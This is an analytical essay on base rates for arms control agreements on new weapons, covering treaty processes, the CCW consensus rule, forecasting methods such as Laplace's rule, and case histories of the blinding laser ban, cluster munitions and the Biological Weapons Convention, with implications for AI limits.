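# Base rates for arms control agreements on emerging technologies and what they predict for AI

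## How arms control agreements are made and what a base rate measures

Arms control is agreement between states to limit the development, production, possession, spread or use of a weapon. States have long tried it on technologies that were new at the time. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists agreements that European powers signed between 1868 and 1936 on exploding bullets, poison gas, bombing from the air, submarines and warships. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War, and governments have now begun to discuss limits on artificial intelligence (AI). One way to judge where those discussions will lead is to use the share of earlier attempts that worked, called the base rate, as a first estimate of the chance that the next attempt will work.

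States usually compete in military technology without any arms control agreement, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. A base rate for such agreements therefore depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success.

### Kinds of agreement

Some agreements ban the use of a weapon without banning possession. One covers lasers designed to blind people permanently. It also forbids trade in them, but a state may still develop and stockpile them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. A ban on possession goes further. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines obliges its parties to destroy their stocks and make no more. A numerical limit leaves the weapon legal but caps the quantity, as New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, did for long-range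 nuclear weapons. A non-proliferation rule aims to stop a weapon from spreading. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. States can also endorse non-binding norms, which carry no legal obligation. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime restrict exports of certain classes of missile on this basis.

Scholars disagree about whether that last type belongs in the count. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett 2025), a Secure World Foundation study based on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, leaves out the missile regime because it is not legally binding and involves no exchange of promises. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success and add that legal status seems to matter little to whether an agreement works. They support this with examples, such as armies breaking a binding ban on poison gas in the First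 World War, but not with a tally, so it is only a reasonable suspicion. A count of treaties alone will include fewer attempts, and fewer successes, than one that also includes informal arrangements.

### From proposal to law

A multilateral treaty usually starts as a proposal from one government or a small group, often with campaigners or scientists behind it. Little happens formally until a negotiating body has a mandate, a decision that sets what it may discuss or draft, and by when. Diplomats fight hard over the wording. In 2023, states gave the talks on autonomous weapons a mandate to produce elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), which left open whether the result would be binding.

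Negotiation follows, and if it succeeds, the participating states adopt a final text. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. A government that signs the treaty signals that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the formal consent that makes a state a party, and in many countries it requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force, binding the states that have ratified it, once it meets a condition in its text, typically a minimum number of ratifications.

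The length of this process depends on which events mark its start and end. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons outright and provides for inspections to verify compliance, illustrates this well because its stages are so far apart. The dates are from Bennett.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First draft convention, 1968 | Adoption, 1992 | 24 |
| Formal negotiations, 1984 | Adoption, 1992 | 8 |
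| Adoption, 1992 | Entry into force, 1997 | Under 5 |
| First draft convention, 1968 | Entry into force, 1997 | 29 |

All four figures correctly measure how long something took, but they are easy to confuse. Bennett's own database lists about eight years for the chemical treaty in its column for the time from official proposal to adoption, yet it dates the official proposal to 1968. Informal discussion started even earlier, at least twenty years before the draft. Bennett's interviewees said it is normal for officials to work out definitions and inspection methods for years or decades and then wait for a political opening.

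The last stage, from adoption to entry into force, varies just as much. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground took about two months, because only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had to ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, requires ratification by every state that possesses nuclear weapons, among others, and has never entered into force. Its formal negotiation was fairly quick when timed to adoption, but the process is still unfinished when timed to entry into force.

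### The CCW and the consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a forum that comes up repeatedly in the history of new weapons. It dates from 1980, took effect in 1983 and has 128 parties, according to the treaty register's entry for the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The restrictions are in five protocols attached to it, which are separate legal instruments that states join one by one. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counted 126 parties to the convention in July 2023, but only 109 to the laser protocol and 97 to the one on leftover explosives. The parties hold a review conference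 every five years, and any party may propose a new protocol at any time, so states can add rules for a new weapon without starting a new treaty from scratch.

The CCW's consensus rule makes agreement difficult. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that consensus in disarmament talks means that no state formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, because a government can let a text through while disliking parts of it, put its reservations on record, and later decline to join the treaty. But one government can still block any decision, and others that share its view can keep quiet and let it take the blame. The rule applies to procedure as well as substance, so a dispute about who may attend can delay the substantive talks. Russia stalled a CCW conference in November 2026 over the rights of observers, according to Arete News'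 *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Supporters of a blocked text can take it to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, or leave the UN forum and negotiate with willing states. The General Assembly adopted the 1996 test ban, with India voting against. It also adopted the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional arms, by 154 votes to 3 after North Korea, Iran and Syria had objected to the text at the negotiating conference. Supporters left the UN forum to negotiate the agreements on anti-personnel mines and, later, cluster munitions.

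The significance of an adopted text depends partly on the forum. A consensus body can adopt a text only if none of the military powers taking part objects, whereas a vote can pass one without the support of any state whose weapons it concerns. Consensus bodies should therefore produce fewer treaties, but powerful states should be more likely to join them. A single count that combines both kinds of forum hides that difference.

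### Three outcomes

Success in arms control can mean at least three things: that states adopted a text, that the major powers joined it, or that behaviour changed. The major powers here are the United States, Russia and China unless stated otherwise.

A treaty can achieve one of these outcomes without the others. In 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with 122 votes in favour, one against and one abstention, but Ebo and Prizeman record that no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. No major power has joined the treaty, and Bennett finds that it has had very little tangible effect so far.

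With the 1996 test ban, by contrast, behaviour changed much more than the treaty's legal status would suggest. States adopted it, but the United States and China signed without ratifying, and it is not in force. Bennett's record, which runs to January 2025, lists nuclear tests after the treaty's adoption only by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had joined. It is harder to say how much of this change to credit to the treaty, since the established nuclear powers had already run many tests and may have had less need of new ones. States have also shown restraint without a written agreement. Lamberth and Scharre cite the two Cold War superpowers' limited deployment of neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons.

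The Chemical Weapons Convention does well on all three. It has 193 parties, including the three major powers, and they have destroyed enormous stockpiles. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and Bennett also lists the Russian nerve agent attack in Britain as a violation. Few agreements have a perfect record, so counting only perfect ones as successes would be a mistake.

The same feature of a treaty can also make one outcome more likely and another less likely. Bennett's interviewees thought that verification provisions, such as inspections, which let parties check on each other, make a treaty harder to conclude but more effective once concluded. This is testimony from practitioners, most of them Western, rather than a measured effect, but it is reason enough to score adoption and effectiveness separately.

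### Counting attempts

A base rate needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Suppose a researcher lists twenty proposals to ban new weapons. Five became treaties, five were abandoned by their sponsors, and ten are still under discussion, so the share adopted so far is 25%. The share might be lower if the list included only proposals on dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), and higher if it included every sort of arms control. No class is the correct one, since a narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases to count.

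The worst mistakes come from how cases are selected. If a researcher builds the list from signed treaties, every case is a success and the adoption rate is 100%. This is a selection effect, because the outcome determined which cases were counted. Bennett, for example, picked ten treaties from 35 that had already been enacted, partly for their many ratifications, good compliance and reduction of harm. That is a sensible way to study how successful treaties come about, as Bennett aimed to do. But neither the ten nor the 35 can be used to calculate a success rate, because they exclude proposals that were never enacted.

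Of the twenty proposals, five have succeeded, five have failed and ten are unfinished. The success rate is 50% if the unfinished ones are left out, which may be too high, and 25% if they are counted as failures, which will be too low if any of them later succeed. The final share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on how many of the ten succeed.

The better method is to also count the years that open cases have gone without a treaty. Suppose ten proposals each took six years to finish, with five adopted and five abandoned, and ten others have each been open for twelve years. The finished cases alone give five adoptions in 60 years of talks, or about 8% a year. Adding the 120 years from the open cases gives five adoptions in 180 years, or just under 3% a year. Leaving out unfinished cases makes treaties look more likely and faster than they are, because slow negotiations are the most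 likely to be unfinished. Statisticians call unfinished cases censored. The talks on autonomous weapons are one such case. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that in November 2026 the talks gained a mandate to start drafting an instrument, but no specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### When there is only one case

Sometimes there are no good comparisons, only a single effort that has gone on for a while without result. Laplace's rule of succession, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a default estimate. It assumes that the event has some fixed chance of happening each year, that nobody knows this chance, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the outset. After *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next *m* years is then

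*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

For a hypothetical weapon that states have discussed banning for twelve years without a treaty, the chance of a treaty within the next three years is 3/(12 + 3 + 1), or 3/16, about 19%. Calculating year by year gives the same answer. The chance of no treaty is 13/14 in the first year. If none is signed, it rises to 14/15 in the second year and then 15/16 in the third, because each year without a treaty is further evidence that the annual chance is low. Multiplying the three fractions gives a 13/16 chance of no treaty, which leaves 3/16 for a treaty.

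The result is sensitive to the start date. If the first proposal came twelve years ago but the negotiators got their mandate only four years ago, counting from the mandate gives 3/8, or about 38%, for the same three years. Either start date is defensible, so a forecast should state which one it uses. The rule also greatly overestimates the chances of new proposals, since it gives any proposal a 50% chance of becoming a treaty in its first year. It also ignores politics, so the estimate doesn't change when there is a new government or a new mandate.

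For those reasons, a forecast needs evidence besides the waiting time. The history of a single negotiation can show who blocked the text and what eventually changed their position, but not whether negotiations usually go that way. Counts over many agreements show how often something happens, but two technologies with the same record may have reached it for unrelated reasons. Theories of why rivals accept or refuse limits give grounds for deciding whether an old frequency should carry over to a technology with different properties.

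## Blinding lasers and cluster munitions: one ban made by consensus, one made outside it

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus to ban lasers built to blind people. In November 2011, still requiring consensus, they gave up on a protocol about cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. By then 111 states had signed or ratified a much stricter treaty on cluster munitions, which Norway and like-minded governments had organised outside the CCW. The major military powers accepted the laser ban because they had little to give up, but they stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, which would have taken away a weapon they valued.

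### How the laser ban came about

Sweden was the most persistent sponsor of the laser ban. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* dates the first Swedish proposal to 1973, but the effort that led to a treaty began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wanted the ban, recounts what followed in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). A few states interested in such weapons opposed the text, and most of the others thought the subject was science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden met the same indifference when it raised the matter at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987.

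The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991 to collect evidence on the technology, the injuries and the law. At one meeting, experts compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of any rule argued that a soldier was better off blinded than dead. Thirty-seven government officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity, along with six scientists. The participants disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and thought a new CCW protocol was the sensible place for it.

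In 1993 France asked for a CCW review conference so that states could tighten the existing protocol on mines. Only steady Swedish pressure left room on the agenda for other proposals, such as a ban on blinding lasers. When the preparatory group finally held a session on new protocols, in August 1994, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke on lasers favoured a ban. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one, and only the United States opposed having any protocol on lasers. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that a ban would cause more trouble for legitimate battlefield lasers than its humanitarian benefit justified. The conference was likely to work by consensus, so the US objection alone could have blocked the protocol.

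The American position changed within eight months. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its power to injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that could blind at up to a kilometre. Doswald-Beck thinks both products helped the campaign by showing officials who had considered such weapons remote that they existed and would spread. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, and the Pentagon began a high-level review. Three members of Congress had been writing to the administration since December, and 51 senators and representatives signed a similar letter on 31 July. On 1 September the defense secretary, William Perry, announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and would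 support negotiations on a ban, though he added that other military lasers were vital.

The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September, and the chairman of the laser talks set aside four half-days for them. China, which had not yet taken a position, said at the first session that it was ready to negotiate. The parties adopted Protocol IV on 13 October. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, it entered into force on 30 July 1998, six months after Hungary deposited the twentieth ratification. All three major powers have since joined, though the United States did so only in 2009.

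States adopted the blinding laser ban 22 years after the first Swedish proposal, nine years after the Red Cross conference and 14 months after the first formal session on lasers. The negotiation could be short because the ICRC had already done the technical work and the only declared opponent had reversed its position three weeks before the review conference.

### What the protocol bans and what it leaves legal

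Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and any transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. The ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several.

Much of this wording came from Perry's announcement. Delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose, and Britain preferred "primarily". The American delegation said the word also covered weapons for which blinding was only one function. The ICRC urged delegates to write that reading into the text, and they did.

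The protocol became weaker on other points. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four refused, arguing that this would need verification and there was no time to negotiate it. An earlier draft would have prohibited aiming any laser at people's eyes as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers using laser rangefinders might then face war crimes charges. A small group of states worked out a replacement in private and presented it as the only possible compromise. Under Article 2, governments must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with other lasers, for instance through training. Article 3 exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military use, including using lasers against optical equipment.

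That exemption is the protocol's largest gap. A laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it, but within weeks of the protocol's adoption the European Parliament listed lasers that target optical systems among its loopholes. The protocol also does not ban lasers that burn people. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, treats this as an anomaly.

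Armed forces gave up few actual weapons. Britain put the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it, and Doswald-Beck knew of no other blinding laser that any state had deployed. The United States sent two systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them, according to Human Rights Watch. The organisation had found ten active or dormant American programmes by May 1995 and then identified six more. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted system on 5 October 1995, during the Vienna talks, and Norinco appears to have taken its laser off the market.

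Supporters celebrated the protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle, but a case from the Gulf War complicates that claim. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) relays the ICRC's account of an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while he was looking through a rangefinder. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon, though a flash from a bunker is weak evidence of what device produced it.

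The laser ban did well by all three measures of success. States adopted it, the major powers joined, and no state is known to have used the prohibited weapon in war since. It is harder to say how much of this restraint the protocol caused, because the United States changed its policy and cancelled its main programme before there was a treaty. But it did so partly to lead the negotiations, so the prospect of an agreement probably had some effect on those decisions.

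### Is the laser ban a precedent for autonomous weapons?

Twenty years later, the laser protocol became an argument in the CCW's discussions of autonomous weapons. In November 2015, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic urged delegates, in a memorandum titled *Precedent for Preemption*, to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies deployed them, as their predecessors had done with lasers. In 1995, too, states had disagreed about whether existing law already covered the weapon, and they had settled the question with a new rule. They had also worried about losing useful technology, but lasers for guiding weapons and for eye surgery flourished after the ban. The memorandum adds a strategic reason why advanced militaries could accept a ban. Experts at the 1991 meeting had predicted that rich countries would keep their monopoly on blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most, after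 which everybody would have them.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) answered the same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She calls the ban by far the most successful on a new type of weapon, but attributes its success to features that autonomous weapons lack. States knew exactly which capability they were giving up in 1995, and they had substitutes. Lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, such as those US forces used in Iraq, can often do the same job, and lasers that kill stayed legal. Autonomous weapons, she argues, are already in use, and nothing else can replace them where a human would die or react too slowly. Nobody has agreed where an ordinary automated system ends and a prohibited one begins, and an inspector could not easily tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously. Crootof associates a dozen conditions with successful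 bans and finds only one, pressure from civil society, clearly present for autonomous weapons.

The memorandum partly anticipated this objection. It concedes that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare" and that autonomous weapons might be, and it concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons is therefore more urgent. That is a fair reason to want a ban, but it does little to show that states will agree to one. If a weapon could transform warfare, governments have more to fear from their rivals having it, but also more to lose by giving it up. Crootof has the better argument about what states are likely to do.

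The laser protocol is still a partial precedent, because it shows that a consensus body can ban a weapon before it is widespread and that the most important opponent can become a supporter in under a year. It also suggests that the easiest autonomous weapon to ban would be a narrow, clearly defined type that armies can do without. Crootof herself thinks states might regulate weapons they refuse to ban, and recommends a framework convention with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

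### From Ottawa to Oslo

The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers failed at its main task. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that delegates completed the laser protocol but not the stronger rules on landmines. When the landmine talks resumed in 1996, they produced tighter restrictions but no ban. In October of that year, Canada hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments and campaigners in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that they had yet to negotiate. Delegates negotiated the text in Oslo that September, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States made several demands, including an exception for mines in Korea, but could neither get them accepted nor block the text. It therefore stayed out, and 122 states signed in Ottawa on schedule.

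Norway copied this method for cluster munitions a decade later. Many of the small bombs these weapons scatter fail to explode on landing and then act like landmines, killing people years afterwards. Governments had long known about the problem, and Sweden and several others had proposed banning some cluster munitions in 1974. In the war of July and August 2006, Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon, mostly in the last days before the ceasefire, and left villages and fields full of unexploded bombs. At a CCW review conference that November, around 30 countries called for action, but the conference agreed only to more discussion. On 17 November Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his government would hold its own conference. The Acronym Institute attributes this decision to frustration with the CCW's inertia.

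The Oslo Process had four features in common with the Ottawa talks. First, the participants fixed the goal before they negotiated. The *Oslo Declaration* (Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions, 2007), issued on 23 February, committed states to a binding ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". According to Swissinfo, 49 states attended and only Poland, Romania and Japan did not approve the declaration, while the United States and Russia stayed away. A government that opposed a ban could join later meetings but could not easily reopen the question of whether to have one. The negotiators still had to decide which munitions caused unacceptable harm, and this became the main subject of the talks.

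The declaration also set a deadline of the end of 2008. A delegation that disliked a proposal in the CCW could ask for another year of study, but in the Oslo Process delay meant missing a date that its government had publicly accepted. The rules for the final conference in Dublin also allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority if general agreement proved impossible. Delegates never needed to vote, but any government considering holding out knew that the others could go ahead without it.

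Finally, the ICRC, UN agencies and the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of non-governmental organisations, took part from the first meeting. They kept attention on the injuries the weapons caused rather than on their military usefulness. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster Munitions* describes this close partnership and emphasis on harm as the Ottawa model applied again.

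On 30 May 2008, 15 months after the declaration, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) calls this a humanitarian and disarmament milestone. The convention bans use, production, transfer and stockpiling, and obliges parties to clear contaminated land. It entered into force on 1 August 2010, after 30 ratifications.

The negotiators made concessions even though the major powers did not take part. The treaty does not cover certain shells that carry only a few guided submunitions, and it lets parties join military operations with allies that have not joined the treaty. Those terms made membership easier for countries that fight alongside the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) reports that 20 of NATO's 28 members, including Britain, France and Germany, had signed or joined by November 2011.

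We cannot tell from the landmine and cluster munitions talks which of the four features mattered most, because both had all four. Both also had a wealthy sponsor and concerned a weapon with many visible victims, which proposals on emerging technologies often lack.

### The same weapon under the consensus rule

The CCW worked on cluster munitions during the same years. The United States had opposed negotiating there, but in 2007 it asked for a mandate to do so. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British campaign group Article 36, describes this reversal as a reaction to the Oslo Process.

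| | Oslo Process | CCW |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Norway announces its conference | States agree only to more discussion |
| 2007 | 46 states commit to a ban by 2008 | United States asks for a mandate |
| 2008 | 107 states adopt the treaty | Little progress |
| 2010 | Treaty enters into force | Chairman proposes banning munitions made before 1980 |
| 2011 | 111 states have signed or ratified | No consensus, and the talks end |

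The CCW's final draft would have banned cluster munitions produced before 1 January 1980 and restricted newer ones. States could have waited 12 years after ratification before applying the restrictions to newer types that failed the safety standards. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reports strong support from the United States and at least tacit support from China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea. The United States said the 1980 cutoff would cover more than two million of its own weapons. But consensus among the producers was never certain, because Pakistan called the date arbitrary and discriminatory.

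Supporters of the Oslo treaty led the opposition. Norway's delegate said that 90% of the victims were civilians, regardless of when the weapon was made. Critics also noted that American policy already met or exceeded the draft's requirements, and some doubted that anyone still intended to use munitions that old. They most feared that a new protocol would legitimize modern cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch reported concern among them that states would, for the first time, adopt rules weaker than their existing ones on the same subject.

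Not even all the states that had joined the Oslo treaty shared this view. Australia and Germany were willing to work with the draft. France argued that the draft would affect four to five times as many weapons as the Oslo treaty alone, and that limiting something does not legitimise it, just as a ceiling on emissions does not legitimise pollution.

The last session, on 25 November 2011, shows how the consensus rule works. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011), the American delegate proposed deleting several references to the use of cluster munitions, and the meeting paused for 50 minutes to consider the amendments. Costa Rica then spoke for 50 states and said that the text did not command a consensus. When the president nevertheless asked whether anybody opposed it, the delegate from Honduras expressed surprise at the question. Poland complained that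 the 50 were not even a majority, but the rule did not require a majority to block the text. The conference deleted the decision from its final document.

The Oslo and CCW negotiations were not independent, so their outcomes do not by themselves show that voting works and consensus fails. Without the Oslo Process, the United States might never have sought a CCW mandate. The Oslo treaty then made failure in the CCW more likely by giving 50 governments more reason to reject a modest protocol. The consensus rule is usually thought to protect military powers, but here their opponents used it to block the protocol.

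In the laser negotiations, by contrast, the holdout was a single government that had developed the weapon but not yet adopted it, and domestic critics persuaded it to change course. In 2011 the disagreement was between two large groups, and no text could satisfy both. The states with big arsenals would reject any treaty that took away their modern munitions, while the states that had already renounced those munitions would reject any treaty that allowed them.

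Cluster munitions count as one success if the base rate is calculated per weapon, but as one success and one failure if it is calculated per negotiation. Counting only the Oslo treaty leaves out the failed negotiation, which involved the major powers.

### Who stayed out, and what they have done since

The Oslo treaty has 112 parties, according to a background paper from the treaty's secretariat (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) counts 124 member countries, including 12 that have signed but are not bound as parties. None of the three major powers has signed, and neither have India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea or Ukraine. Lithuania joined and then left in 2025.

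The parties have complied closely with the treaty. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) summarises the Cluster Munition Coalition's latest annual survey, which found no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state since joining. Forty-two parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs. Some of the parties would never have used cluster munitions anyway, so not all of this restraint is due to the treaty. However, several members had been among the biggest users and producers, and for them destroying their stocks was a real change.

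The effect on outsiders is weaker. France's delegate said in 2011 that the treaty could influence the big producers only through stigma, since they had no intention of joining. There are signs that stigma worked for a while. The United States has had an export moratorium in its annual defence budget since 2009, and Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons. Even so, UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that ten countries, all non-members, used them in the treaty's first 15 years.

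Much of this restraint ended during the war in Ukraine. Russia has used old and newly developed cluster munitions there since 2022, and Ukraine has used cluster munitions too, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine. The moratorium did not prevent them, because American law lets the president approve such aid as vital to national security. In August 2026, the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye transfer 47,000 artillery shells, 2,524 rockets and 70 missiles to Ukraine. Together they contain over ten million small bombs, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026).

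Among other non-members, Israel has resumed production of cluster munitions under a contract with the Pentagon, and Iran, Myanmar and Thailand all used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Worldwide, cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Stigma seems to have restrained non-members much less once they were at war or arming an ally than when they had little need of the weapons.

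It is uncertain whether the rejected CCW protocol would have done better. Russia and Ukraine both said in 2011 that the 1980 cutoff would cover large parts of their stocks, and it would have covered over two million American weapons alone, more than the Oslo treaty's parties have destroyed so far. But Russia would have had to ratify the protocol and obey it, and newer munitions would have stayed legal, at least for a time. Türkiye, for example, used American licences that began in 1987 to make some of the weapons it now wants to send to Ukraine, so the protocol's outright ban would not have covered them.

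## Biological weapons: a quick ban without inspections

Unlike the laser protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans production, along with development and possession, but it does not provide for inspections. States adopted it in December 1971, a little over three years after Britain first suggested it. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly violated it for at least 17 years. Attempts to add verification have so far failed.

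### From a British paper to a treaty

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and germs in war but let states keep making and storing both. For decades, diplomats discussed the two kinds of weapon together, usually within plans for general disarmament, and made no progress. In 1968, according to UNODA, Britain proposed separating them and dealing with biological weapons first. The document list in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* dates the British working paper to 6 August. A full draft treaty followed in July 1969.

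The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons and warned that a ban on biological weapons alone might speed up the chemical arms race. The United States backed Britain. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the convention, the Americans reasoned that armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars and that many states kept them to deter an attack in kind. Those states would hesitate to disarm without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Biological weapons presented fewer such problems, so the Americans saw no reason to delay a ban on them.

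On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally and confined the American programme to defensive research. Three months later the White House extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, before any treaty obliged it to. Canada, Sweden and Britain said they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any.

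Even so, the talks produced nothing in 1970. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies reversed their position and submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The American and Soviet delegates, who co-chaired the Geneva committee, agreed on a text by August, and the UN General Assembly approved it on 16 December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it considered the controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part, called the treaty a "sham" the next year but joined in 1984.

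The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The US Senate delayed ratification for more than two years while it argued over whether the Geneva Protocol covered herbicides and riot-control agents, so the convention did not enter into force until 26 March 1975.

### What the negotiators left out

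Separating biological from chemical weapons postponed the harder problem, and Nixon's decision meant that the United States no longer had a biological arsenal to bargain over. The superpowers also avoided a long argument about inspections. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony submitted to the US Congress, that in their joint text they dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

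The British provisions may have been modest. In November 1971 a member of the British parliament asked the government to try to restore one of them, an automatic investigation by the UN Secretary-General whenever a state complained of a biological attack (Hansard, 1971). Such an investigation could have established whether someone had used a weapon, but it would not have included a search for secret factories. Keeping the British text might therefore have done little to expose what the Soviet Union did next.

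Under the final text, parties promise to consult one another about problems, and a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The main prohibition covers agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Whether a laboratory can legally hold a dangerous microbe therefore depends on how much it has and why.

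The BWC left out verification at a time when other arms control treaties included it. In a 2021 note on the convention for the UN, the legal scholar Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov compares it with other treaties of the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, Latin American states set up their own agency to monitor their nuclear-free zone, and the superpowers watched each other's missiles by satellite. But the nuclear treaty required inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, and satellites let the superpowers monitor each other without admitting inspectors. These examples show that states could agree on checks quickly, but not that the superpowers would have accepted foreign inspectors in their own laboratories.

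### The Soviet violation

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, as the General Assembly was approving the ban, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. Leitenberg describes a system of 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Several ministries ran parts of the system, and other parts belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation established in 1973 that made vaccines and medicines as a cover, according to FAS's *Biopreparat*.

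Seven or eight of the plants were ready for a major war and together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving the order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Its bombers could have spread them over Europe, China or Alaska, but not over the rest of the United States. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of biological warheads on intercontinental missiles.

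Historians still do not know why Soviet leaders did this. They may have thought the Americans were cheating too. After Nixon's announcement, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow false messages about a covert US programme until mid-1971. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, notes that this may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg himself concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception did not influence the decision. The United States really had ended its weapons programme, but the treaty had no inspections and so gave it no way to prove this.

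The programme came to light after the director of one of its main institutes defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described it to British and American officials. In March 1990 the two governments asked Moscow to shut it down, and their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times over the next year or so. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, under American pressure, publicly admitted that it had continued until March of that year.

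That September, after more defections, Britain and the United States said the work was still going on and got Russia to agree to open its military laboratories. Russian negotiators stalled over the details until the talks ended in 1996. Three defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, so nobody outside Russia could say for certain whether or when the programme had ended.

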